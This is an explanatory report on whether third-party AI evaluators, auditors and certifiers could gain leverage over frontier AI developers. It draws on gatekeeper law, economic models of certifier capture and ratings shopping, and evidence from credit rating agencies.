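# Could assurance and verification services become the locus of AI governance leverage?

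## What outside checkers of AI do, and what leverage would mean

AI assurance is the independent checking of claims about an AI system, or about the company that built it, on behalf of someone who relies on the result. Most of the claims concern danger, such as the claim that a model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or that thieves could not copy the model from the company's computers. The checkers include small nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, the consultancy Accenture, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They check the frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta.

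Until recently, outside checking of AI companies was limited and depended on goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, contracts were private and varied from job to job, and participation was voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and to let outside evaluators confirm that it was doing so. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work inside the company and noted that Anthropic had signed a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, on terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged weaker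 than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Four kinds of checking

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring what a model, system or company is like, and "assessment" for either. They define an "audit" as a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that the organization's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. Other writers use these words more loosely, so the name of a check is a weaker guide to the checker's power than who pays for the check, who reads the result and who can act on it.

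METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Donations fund METR, while the companies supply access and tokens, the units in which they meter the use of a model. METR published the evaluation, but under the safety frameworks that developers have written for themselves, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body.

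From January 1, 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports. The developer pays for the audit, and either the developer or the state can act on a bad result. A voluntary review by METR (2026) gives some idea of what an audit might contain. It examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR had access to some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the argument. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of this kind among the first AI audits, though only at the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors at the lower levels rely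 heavily on what the company gives them. At the top level, an auditor could rule out deliberate deception, which Brundage and colleagues judged not yet feasible in January 2026.

Certification is pass-or-fail, and products that pass carry a mark, such as the one from Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization. Manufacturers choose to pay for certification, and buyers can look for the mark and refuse products without it. Brundage and colleagues write that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products that lack it, but frontier models have so far sold well without a mark.

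Runtime control operates while a system is in use. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent handle supplier payments and routes each of the agent's actions through another firm's software, which blocks any transfer to an account the bank has not approved. The bank pays for the software and chooses its rules, which the software applies automatically and immediately. The bank's security staff read the logs. Unlike an evaluation or an audit, runtime control checks an action and stops it in a single step. But each block affects only one payment at one customer. The model stays on sale, and its developer may never hear of the incident.

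### What developers decide, and what counts as leverage

A frontier developer today decides what to train, when to release it, to whom, on what terms and with which safeguards. It can keep a model for its own staff, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. It also has considerable control over its own checkers. Developers bring in outside assessors, in the Frontier Model Forum's words, "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Governments can narrow these choices, but the developer makes them first.

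Leverage is the ability to change whether, when or how a developer deploys a model, against that developer's preference. This definition excludes a lot of useful work. For example, government testing institutes in Britain and the United States have examined models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. That probably made the models safer, but the developers chose to take the advice, so these cases don't show what would have happened if they had wanted to release the models anyway.

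Five powers determine how much leverage an assurance provider has:

- access to evidence, meaning the chance to see the models, records and people needed to judge a claim;
- publication without consent, the right to release findings that the developer would rather keep back;
- setting the test, which covers the questions, the methods and the result that counts as a pass;
- stopping deployment, whether by a formal veto or by refusing something the release cannot do without;
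- tenure, which a provider has if the party it checks cannot dismiss it.

A provider can hold one of these and lack the others. For example, an evaluator could work on site with access to every internal system, under a contract that lets it report only to the chief executive. If it found a serious flaw the week before a launch, no customer or regulator would hear of it, and the chief executive could go ahead anyway. In a milder, real case from November 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

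Giving auditors useful access is also harder than it sounds. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need people to talk to.

Some outside checkers can publish freely but have no access to the inside of the companies they assess. Anyone can grade AI developers from public documents, but *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a problem with doing so. If graders mark a company down for secrecy, readers cannot take the grades at face value, and the company can reply that the graders do not know what happens inside it. If graders instead make a best guess about what is undisclosed, a company can get a better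 grade by hiding bad information.

The Frontier Model Forum separates "confirmation", in which outsiders check whether the developer's own tests were sound, from "robustness" assessment, in which they bring their own methods. Only robustness assessment gives outsiders any control over the test questions. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, which makes it much harder to tune a model to them. It also matters who sets the pass mark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold and decides what to do when a model crosses it.

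Evaluators generally have not asked for the power to stop a release. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organization leaders signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, full editorial control, protection from retaliation over their methods or findings, and public release of the evidence after a limited, temporary redaction process. They did not ask for a say over deployment, perhaps because they thought no company would let them in on those terms. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, one of the evaluators, raises the concern that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development.

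Tenure is the easiest of the five to overlook. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR relies on donors, so Anthropic cannot cut its pay. But Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, which comes close to dismissal for an evaluator whose work depends on being inside the company.

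### When influence would be comparable

A provider has influence comparable to a developer's if it can repeatedly delay releases the developer wants, or attach conditions to them, without a government ordering it to do so each time.

The test includes "repeatedly" because any company may give way once to avoid bad press. The clause about governments excludes cases where an agency blocks a model and the evaluator only supplied the memo. But if a statute barred any release without a certificate, and a private body decided who got one, that body would pass the test, even though its power began with a legislature. Passing would not make a provider the developer's equal, because it would still have no say over what the developer trains next.

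### Gatekeepers

Legal scholars use the term "gatekeepers" for private parties in something like this position, who can disrupt wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it but might be able to prevent it. An accountant has no police powers but can hold up a fraudulent share offering by refusing to sign off the company's accounts, provided that the company cannot proceed without the signature.

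Most AI evaluators do not meet that condition. If an evaluator withdraws, the developer loses a report but can still release the model. Withdrawing would hurt the developer only if a buyer, insurer, investor or legislature already required the report. Brundage and colleagues hope for demand from several of these sources. They recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, and they expect insurers to need audit data to price AI risks.

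Even gatekeepers whose clients need them have a mixed reputation. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on their moral responsibility, attributes the scandals at Enron and other corporations partly to gatekeeper failures, and notes that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, adds that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they must monitor, that they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing harm, and that large transactions involve several gatekeepers, with gaps between what each one covers.

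Tuch was assessing a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity. A gatekeeper loses less by reporting than by refusing, so it might report earlier than it would refuse. Tuch favored the idea but warned that if courts read the immunity broadly, a gatekeeper that had made its report would have less reason to keep looking.

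### The case for outside checks, and Bogen's objection

Supporters of private auditing, such as Brundage and colleagues, argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep people with the right expertise and to keep up with new models, whereas private auditors can pay more and expand faster. Full public disclosure can't replace auditing because some of the detail is commercially sensitive or would help attackers, but an expert can examine it in confidence and report a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want oversight divided among several institutions so that none, including the state, holds all the power over AI. In their scheme, private bodies do the auditing, while public authorities accredit or supervise them and punish negligent work.

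Some of the people who make this case have an interest in it. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute set up to promote frontier AI auditing. The developers are keen too. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence either way, because it might reflect real alarm about their own products or an expectation that the inspectors will be easy to manage.

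Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised the objection with Rubio-Licht in the same article. Outside testers can spot a model's flaws before the public encounters them, Bogen said, but they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Bogen named measurement standards, channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, a requirement to fix deficiencies, and a clear allocation of responsibilities, without which evaluation could turn into box-ticking. Bogen also called evaluators' work "a critical piece of the puzzle" and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published three days later.

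Bogen's list overlaps with the five powers. Measurement standards relate to setting the test, channels for bad news to publication, and a requirement to fix deficiencies to stopping deployment. But evaluators cannot create most of these themselves. A binding duty to repair a model has to come from a legislature, a regulator or a customer too large to refuse, so if Bogen is right, an evaluator's leverage depends mostly on someone else's power. Supporters of private checking can accept that and still be right if buyers and insurers turn out to be willing to back evaluators.

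## Economic models of certifiers: when they gain power and when they are captured

If buyers refused AI models that lacked a certificate, the certifier could make large profits without telling buyers very much. Economists have studied this in simplified markets where the seller knows how good its product is, the buyers don't, and a third party can inspect it. Much of the work concerns credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will default, but the reasoning also applies to anyone who passes or fails a client's product for a fee.

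### How a certifier can earn a lot by revealing little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in a class of markets, a certifier without rivals would reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can still take a large share of the total gain from trade. The main assumptions, listed in Jeon and Lovo's (2013) survey of the theory, *Credit rating industry*, are that the certifier inspects perfectly, charges everyone the same fee, and commits in advance to a disclosure rule.

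Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, a good of quality 70 is worth $70 to a buyer, and goods cost nothing to make. Buyers assume any uncertified good is worthless. The certifier charges $50 and gives the same certificate to every seller who pays.

1. If every seller pays, a certificate tells buyers nothing about quality. The average certified good is worth $50, so buyers offer $50.
2. Each seller receives $50 and hands it to the certifier. Selling without a certificate would bring in nothing, so even the owner of a good worth $95 cannot do better. (A fee a cent lower would give sellers a positive reason to pay.)
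3. No uncertified goods reach the market, so nothing ever contradicts the buyers' presumption.

The certifier ends up with the full value of the average good. If the certifier and the presumption both disappeared, buyers would know just as much as before and would still pay $50, but the sellers would keep the money.

Exact grading would earn the certifier only a quarter of what the empty certificate earned. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out that case for the same even spread of quality. If inspection costs nothing, the most profitable fee is $25, and only sellers with goods worth more than $50 pay it. Uncertified goods then sell for their true average of $25, so a seller whose good is worth exactly $50 nets $25 with or without a certificate. Half the sellers pay the fee, so the certifier's income averages $12.50 per seller in the market.

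The example depends heavily on how suspicious buyers are of uncertified goods. If they valued those goods at $30, no seller would pay more than $20 for the certificate. Frontier models already sell well without a certificate, so their developers would probably not pay much for a voluntary one today.

The example also assumes that sellers cannot improve their goods, which matters because a certificate that everyone receives gives them no reason to try. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose quality and finds that a certifier strengthens the incentive to make good products, although quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. This model is closer to AI, where developers decide how much to spend on safety.

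Competition can make the empty certificate unsustainable. If a rival certifier offered to publish exact quality for $40, the owner of the good worth $95 would switch, because they would clear $55 instead of nothing. The average quality of goods with the old certificate would then fall, buyers would pay less for them, and more sellers would leave. Asseyer and Weksler, in *Certification Design with Common Values*, trace this "unraveling" argument to papers published between 1978 and 1981. Lizzeri concluded that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but not that it always does.

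The monopolist in the example holds two of the five powers, since it sets the test and decides what to publish. But it has no leverage over what goes on sale, because it passes everyone. A certifier can therefore make money without having leverage, so a profitable AI assurance industry would not by itself show that developers had lost any control over their releases.

### Why an honest certifier needs a lot to lose

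The certifier in Lizzeri's model reveals little but never lies, whereas Strausz's model allows it to lie. In each period a new seller arrives with one good, and the certifier can offer to give it the top grade without inspecting it, in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality after using the good, and if the certificate was false, they never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe now against all its future fees.

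Whether it stays honest depends on its discount factor, the value today of a dollar it will receive next period. With quality and money measured from 0 to 1, Strausz's condition is:

discount factor ≥ λ(1 − f) / [λ(1 − f) + (1 − 2f)(f − c)]

Here f is the fee for honest certification, c is the cost of an inspection, and λ is the value to the certifier of a dollar in bribes. On the earlier scale of 0 to 100, if the fee is $25, inspection is free and bribes keep their full value, the certifier resists bribery only if it values next period's dollar at 85.7 cents or more. The owner of a poor good would pay a bribe of up to $75, because the good would sell for $25 uncertified and $100 with a false top grade. If a dollar of bribe is worth 20 cents to the certifier, perhaps because it comes as an awkward favor, the threshold falls to about 55 cents.

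A certifier that charges more than the most profitable fee can be easier to trust. At a fee of $29, fewer sellers seek certification, so better goods remain in the uncertified pool and its price rises to $29. A false top grade then gains a seller less, and the largest bribe a seller would pay falls to $71. The effect is tiny with these numbers (the threshold drops from 85.7 to 85.4 cents), but it contradicts the usual presumption that lower fees are better for everyone except the certifier.

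Strausz's most important conclusion for AI assurance is that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that price competition tends to leave a single certifier. Honesty protects a certifier's income from all its future clients, while the gain from cheating comes from one client at a time. If two certifiers share a market, each has less future income to lose, so it must charge more per job to stay honest.

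The same logic explains why sellers hire certifiers when they could build their own reputations. In Strausz's extension, several long-lived sellers take turns bringing a good to market. A seller that vouches for itself risks only its own future sales, while an outside certifier risks losing fees from the whole group. With free inspection and full-value bribes, the certifier has the advantage once there are three or more sellers.

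Strausz thought that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 might make the capture of auditors more likely. The Act made American auditors give up consulting for the companies they audit, because Congress wanted to remove a channel for disguised bribes. But it also reduced the future income that an honest auditor stood to lose.

All of this assumes that buyers always detect a false certificate and never forgive one. Strausz acknowledged that imperfect detection would need a more complicated theory. The assumption fits AI safety badly because an evaluator could wrongly pass a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, and the mistake might never come to light if nobody used the model that way.

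### A simple honesty condition

This illustration, which isn't from any of these papers, focuses on imperfect detection. A checker has N equal clients, each worth V in future income. One client wants a pass it doesn't deserve. If the checker refuses, that client leaves and the checker loses V. If the checker agrees, someone exposes the false pass with probability p, and the checker then loses every client and pays damages of L.

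Refusing costs V. Giving in costs p × (NV + L) on average. Honesty therefore pays if:

p ≥ V / (NV + L)

When L is zero, this simplifies to p ≥ 1/N. The table gives the lowest chance of exposure that keeps the checker honest, assuming each client is worth $20 million.

| Number of clients | No liability | Liability of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 6.25% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.9% |

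With six clients and liability, the threshold is 20 / (120 + 200), or 6.25%. Six is a plausible number for a firm that serves only frontier developers. Liability makes a large difference to such a firm and almost none to one with 100 clients, which already has $2 billion of business at stake. However, a small checker can lose only what its assets and insurance cover. If these come to $20 million, a court award of $200 million is in effect an award of $20 million, and the six-client threshold rises from 6.25% to 14.3%.

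The problem is worse when clients differ in size. Suppose one of the six provides half of the checker's $120 million. Without liability, refusing that client would be financially worthwhile for the checker only if the chance of exposure reached 50%.

If clients cannot dismiss the checker, it loses nothing by refusing. Any chance of exposure then makes honesty the better choice, provided that exposure would harm the checker. In this illustration, tenure does more to keep the checker honest than any realistic number of clients or amount of liability. The condition also applies to evaluators who take no fees, if V stands for whatever a developer can take away from them, which for a donor-funded group such as METR is mainly access.

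### When reputation is not enough

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused the rating agencies of being deliberately lax in rating mortgage-backed securities. The agencies answered that they would never have risked their reputations. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defense in a model with a single agency. Investors do not know whether the agency is committed to telling the truth or will do whatever pays best. If a project gets a low rating, it does not go ahead, and the agency earns no fee. As investors come to trust the agency, its high ratings become more valuable and it can charge more for them.

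Jeon and Lovo explain that when ratings provide a major part of its income, an opportunistic agency becomes lax as soon as its reputation is strong enough. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes the result as a cycle, in which the agency builds trust with accurate ratings and later exploits it by collecting fees for inflated ones. The agency is more tempted to inflate ratings when a larger share of its business comes from complex products.

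This result holds only if the agency earns more from a good grade than from a bad one. If it earned the same from both, or drew most of its income elsewhere, it would have less to gain by inflating grades. Mathis and colleagues favored a "platform-pays" model, in which the company that wants the rating would no longer pay the agency directly. For AI, this implies that an evaluator's long record of accurate work is poor protection if its income depends on passing models.

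Economic models reach different conclusions about whether payment by the rated party ruins ratings. In the model in *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014), reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers, the companies selling the securities, pay for them. By contrast, *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) finds that trading platforms that publish sellers' reputations and earn a commission on each sale have a built-in incentive to inflate the ratings, because inflated ratings bring more sales.

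Jeon and Lovo's survey helps explain the disagreement by gathering the conditions under which reputation produces truthful ratings. The fees for good and bad grades must not differ too much, and the rater's information must be fairly reliable. The rater must not be in too much of a hurry to build a reputation. It also must not already have too strong a reputation for strictness among clients who know their products are bad, since those clients would go elsewhere.

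AI evaluators may be especially prone to unreliable and hasty ratings. A rater unsure of its evidence tends to give the grade most likely to match the outcome. If nearly everyone expects a model to prove harmless, an evaluator with a worrying but ambiguous test result protects its reputation by agreeing. For this reason, a VoxEU column argued that caring about reputation differs from caring about reliable ratings.

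The difficulty with haste comes from a model of Jeon and Lovo's own, in which a new rater has a limited time to overtake an established one. Suppose that it truthfully gives a project a bad grade. The project does not go ahead, so nobody finds out whether the grade was right, and the new rater has gained no reputation by its honesty. An AI evaluator that persuades a company to shelve a dangerous model has the same problem, since the disaster it prevented leaves no evidence. (It is better off if it can publish the test results and others can repeat them.)

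Jeon and Lovo also describe a model by Frenkel in which a rater builds separate reputations with clients and investors. Clients know the true quality of their own products, so they can tell when a rater has been generous, but investors cannot. A rater can therefore become known among repeat clients as lenient without investors noticing. AI evaluators could build the same kind of private reputation, because there are few frontier developers and each knows far more about its own models than outsiders do.

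### How shopping spoils honest ratings

A client that can choose which opinions to publish can get a favorable result without corrupting any certifier. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this in a 2009 model in which, as Jeon and Lovo explain, every agency reports truthfully. Each agency shows the issuer a provisional rating, and the issuer decides which ratings to publish. Because the issuer picks the highest, published ratings are too high on average.

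In a made-up example, a product's true score is 50, and each honest tester reports 40 or 60 with equal chance. If the client uses one tester and must publish the result, the average published score is 50. If it uses two and publishes the better result, the average rises to 55, because at least one tester will report 60 three times in four. With three testers, the average is 57.5. If the testers are less precise and report 20 or 80, the better of two results averages 65.

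Skreta and Veldkamp emphasized complexity, because opinions about complicated products differ more and give the issuer more choice. Frontier models are very complicated products, and there is no settled way to measure most of their dangers. The result depends on some buyers taking published ratings at face value, since buyers who knew that the issuer had chosen the best of three ratings could discount the score.

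Bolton and colleagues modeled a market in which issuers shop for ratings and agencies can be dishonest. Each investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency sees an imperfect signal of its quality. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Some investors understand everyone's incentives, while others trust ratings completely. An agency that inflates a grade is penalized only if the investment later defaults.

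An agency in this position inflates its ratings when its fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. Suppose its signals are right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and its reputation is worth $100 million. If it sees a bad signal but reports a good one, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $18 million, so it will inflate for any higher fee. If defaults become half as likely, as they might in a boom, it will inflate for any fee above $9 million.

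Bolton and colleagues found that two truthful agencies serve the market worse than one truthful agency. With a single agency, an issuer that gets a bad report can only hide it. With two agencies that disagree, the issuer can publish the good report and hide the bad one, and trusting investors then buy too much. But two truthful agencies do better than one that inflates. A second good rating adds less value than the first, so neither agency can charge as much as a single agency could, and each may have less to gain from lying. That advantage disappeared in a two-period version of the model, where two agencies inflated under exactly the same condition as one.

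These findings differ from Lizzeri's because the models assume different kinds of certifiers. Lizzeri's certifiers keep to their disclosure rules, so the only question is how much they promise to reveal, and a rival can profit by promising more. Strausz's certifiers can take bribes, and the agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game* can shade their reports and let clients hide them. Jeon and Lovo conclude that theory gives no clear answer on whether more competition among raters is good for society, and the evidence from real rating markets is also mixed.

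Theory is more helpful on remedies. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, an upfront fee that does not depend on the grade removes the agency's incentive to inflate it, and compulsory publication of every rating stops clients from shopping for the best one. Together, these measures produce the best outcome that the agencies' information allows. An upfront fee alone still lets the client withhold bad reports, which is one reason why publication without consent belongs among the five powers. But an agency that has already been paid may not investigate properly, so Bolton and colleagues wanted someone to oversee its methods.

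Pollrich and Wagner suggest in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that certifiers can reduce the threat of capture by revealing less, because coarser grades limit the bribes they can extract. A pass mark can't make a barely acceptable product look superb, so a client with such a product gains less by buying one. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential.

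### What a refused certificate costs the developer

None of these economic models directly shows how much a certifier could make a frontier developer change. That depends on what the developer loses if the certifier turns it down. In a hypothetical case, an AI model would earn its developer $900 million over its commercial life, and a certifier demands an extra safeguard that would cost $100 million, including lost sales from the delay.

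If the law allows release without a certificate, the developer compares $100 million with the profit it would lose by releasing uncertified. Suppose it would lose only its cautious customers, who account for 5% of profits, or $45 million. Because that is less than $100 million, the developer releases the model uncertified. The certifier could have won a concession costing up to $45 million.

If the law forbids release without the certificate, the developer loses the whole $900 million by going without it, so it adds the safeguard. The certifier's expertise and evidence are the same in both cases. Buyers who insisted on certification would have the same effect if they accounted for more than one-ninth of the profits.

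The legal requirement gives a certifier less power if the developer can choose among several, because the developer needs a certificate but not from any particular one of them. Suppose a more lenient certifier, also authorized by the state, would pass the model as it is, and switching would cost the developer $20 million in fees and delay. The first certifier's refusal would then cost the developer $20 million, less than in the case with no legal requirement. The requirement can also be weaker if it covers only part of the market. If it applied only in a state that provided 8% of the profits, or $72 million, the developer would do better to stay out of that state than to spend $100 million on the safeguard.

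A legal requirement also does not make the certificate accurate. Jeon and Lovo describe a "regulatory license" view of rating agencies, in which issuers pay for ratings because regulations reward having them, whether or not the ratings are any good. A ban on uncertified releases writes the presumption in Lizzeri's example into law, since a model that no one may sell earns nothing. The certifier can then charge a lot for a meaningless pass, and Jeon and Lovo point out that it has less reason to gather good information.

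Having someone other than the developer pay the certifier is not always better. Jeon and Lovo report an early result by Stahl and Strausz, who found that if a monopoly certifier always tells the truth, society does better when sellers pay than when buyers do. Who chooses the certifier may matter more than who pays. Jeon and Lovo discuss having a central board assign raters to issuers, which would stop a client from picking a lenient rater or dropping a strict one, but they add that the board must choose its criteria carefully. A rater that receives clients whatever the quality of its work has secure business, but it may have no reason to examine those clients closely. A field trial in Gujarat, India, tried random assignment as part of a package of reforms for pollution auditors.

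## Evidence from credit rating agencies

For decades, the credit rating agencies S&P, Moody's and Fitch have affected what companies and governments pay to borrow, although they are private firms that lend no money and have no legal authority over borrowers. Researchers have studied where this influence came from and how the accuracy of the ratings changed.

### How private opinions became powerful

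John Moody published the first securities ratings in April 1909, in a book that investors could buy. No law or investment mandate referred to the ratings. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they still changed bond yields, the returns that investors demand, with higher yields making borrowing more expensive. The agencies' influence therefore came at first from readers who thought the ratings were informative.

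Regulators began to rely on the agencies in the 1930s. In 1931, the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at their purchase price but made them recognize losses on lower-rated bonds. In 1936, the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. From then on, a borrower that fell below BBB could lose banks as buyers of its bonds, whatever individual bankers thought of it.

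The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, went further in 1975 by using ratings to decide how much capital brokerage firms must hold against their securities. It then had to decide whose ratings counted, and its staff chose S&P, Moody's and Fitch as "nationally recognized" agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the SEC never defined the term or explained how another firm could qualify, and its approach was essentially "we know it when we see it." The SEC admitted four more agencies by 2000, but mergers soon reduced the number to three again.

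Investors paid for the early ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, repeat one explanation for the timing: cheap photocopying had let investors share ratings without paying for them. An AI evaluator funded by subscriptions would have the same problem, since subscribers could pass its verdicts on to others.

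### Testing the regulatory license

Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in 1999 that credit rating agencies prospered even though they gave investors little information beyond what was already reflected in bond prices. He attributed their success to the regulatory license, meaning that a rating lets a borrower sell bonds to banks, insurers and funds that face legal limits on what they can hold.

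The idea is hard to test because companies with good ratings usually are safer, so investors would charge them less anyway. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, avoided this problem by studying the SEC's recognition of a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), in February 2003. Investors could already read DBRS's ratings, so recognition changed the ratings' legal effect but not their content.

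After recognition, yields moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. If DBRS rated a company one step higher than the other agencies did, such as A+ rather than A, the company's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points. On $500 million of debt, that would save $1.95 million a year.

Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated better than its rivals did, and was larger near the line between investment grade (BBB− and above) and speculative grade, where many of the legal limits apply. Both results fit the regulatory license explanation better than the possibility that recognition persuaded investors DBRS was good at its job. If it had, DBRS's bad ratings should have raised yields about as much as its good ones lowered them. However, the evidence comes from one agency and one decision.

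DBRS had this effect even though observers expected little of it. Treasury & Risk's *And Then There Were Four* (2003) attributed its admission to complaints that the three incumbents had been slow to downgrade Enron and WorldCom, and predicted little competition from it in the short run. GlobalCapital's *Can Dominion Make A Difference?* reported that many bond professionals doubted it would matter, because it had 41 analysts, compared with 800 at Moody's and 1,000 at S&P. A government could probably give a small AI assurance provider influence just as quickly, before anyone knew whether its judgments were any good.

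Partnoy's theory cannot be the whole story, however, because Moody's ratings moved yields in 1909, when there was no license to sell.

### What changed when issuers paid

For four years in the 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to study how charging issuers affects ratings. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the results.

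Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose, and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or weaker credit quality. If S&P had become more optimistic about the economy, it should have raised its ratings more widely, and Moody's ratings should have risen too.

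But a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) argued that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information. It studied both agencies' switches to issuer-pay and found that issuer-paid ratings were more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. On this reading, S&P had rated some companies too low because it knew too little about them.

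The pattern in S&P's ratings does not distinguish between the two explanations. Private information is probably most useful for judging weak companies, so both predict bigger changes there. The link with fees is harder to explain by information alone, although large issuers may also have more to disclose. Bonsall's evidence on defaults tests accuracy more directly, and it suggests that the issuer-pays model did less harm to ordinary corporate ratings than its critics assume. Payment by issuers could have both given the agency better information and made it more favorable to them. AI developers offer evaluators a similar bargain when they grant access on conditions.

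### What competition did

Many legislators and regulators thought more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which had been much smaller than S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew at different speeds in different industries, they could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings in industries where competition had increased a lot with their ratings in industries where it had increased less.

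As Fitch's share grew, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose, became less closely related to bond yields, and became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. The shift in average ratings was much smaller. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021) put S&P's increase at 0.19 notches for each standard deviation of growth in Fitch's share, equivalent to roughly one company in five moving up a notch.

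Becker and Milbourn went through several other explanations:

- Fitch might have expanded in industries that were booming, but its growth was unrelated to profits or to demand for debt.
- Default might have been harder to predict where Fitch expanded, but accounting ratios predicted it as well as before.
- Ratings shopping could not easily explain the results, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid.

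They also predicted Fitch's later share of each industry from its share in 1995, since Fitch tended to grow more slowly where it was already strong. A prediction based only on 1995 data could not reflect events ten years later. They preferred the explanation that, as in Strausz's model, competition had reduced the future profits that S&P and Moody's could expect from a good reputation.

Later work has made the result less secure. Vu and colleagues report that Bae and colleagues (2015) used similar data and found that the effect disappeared once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries and left out regulated firms. This is a serious objection because Fitch had been strong in utilities and finance from the start. But Vu and colleagues also describe a 2019 study that found a similar effect in Canada, where DBRS, the established agency, responded to S&P's growth with more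 favorable and less informative ratings.

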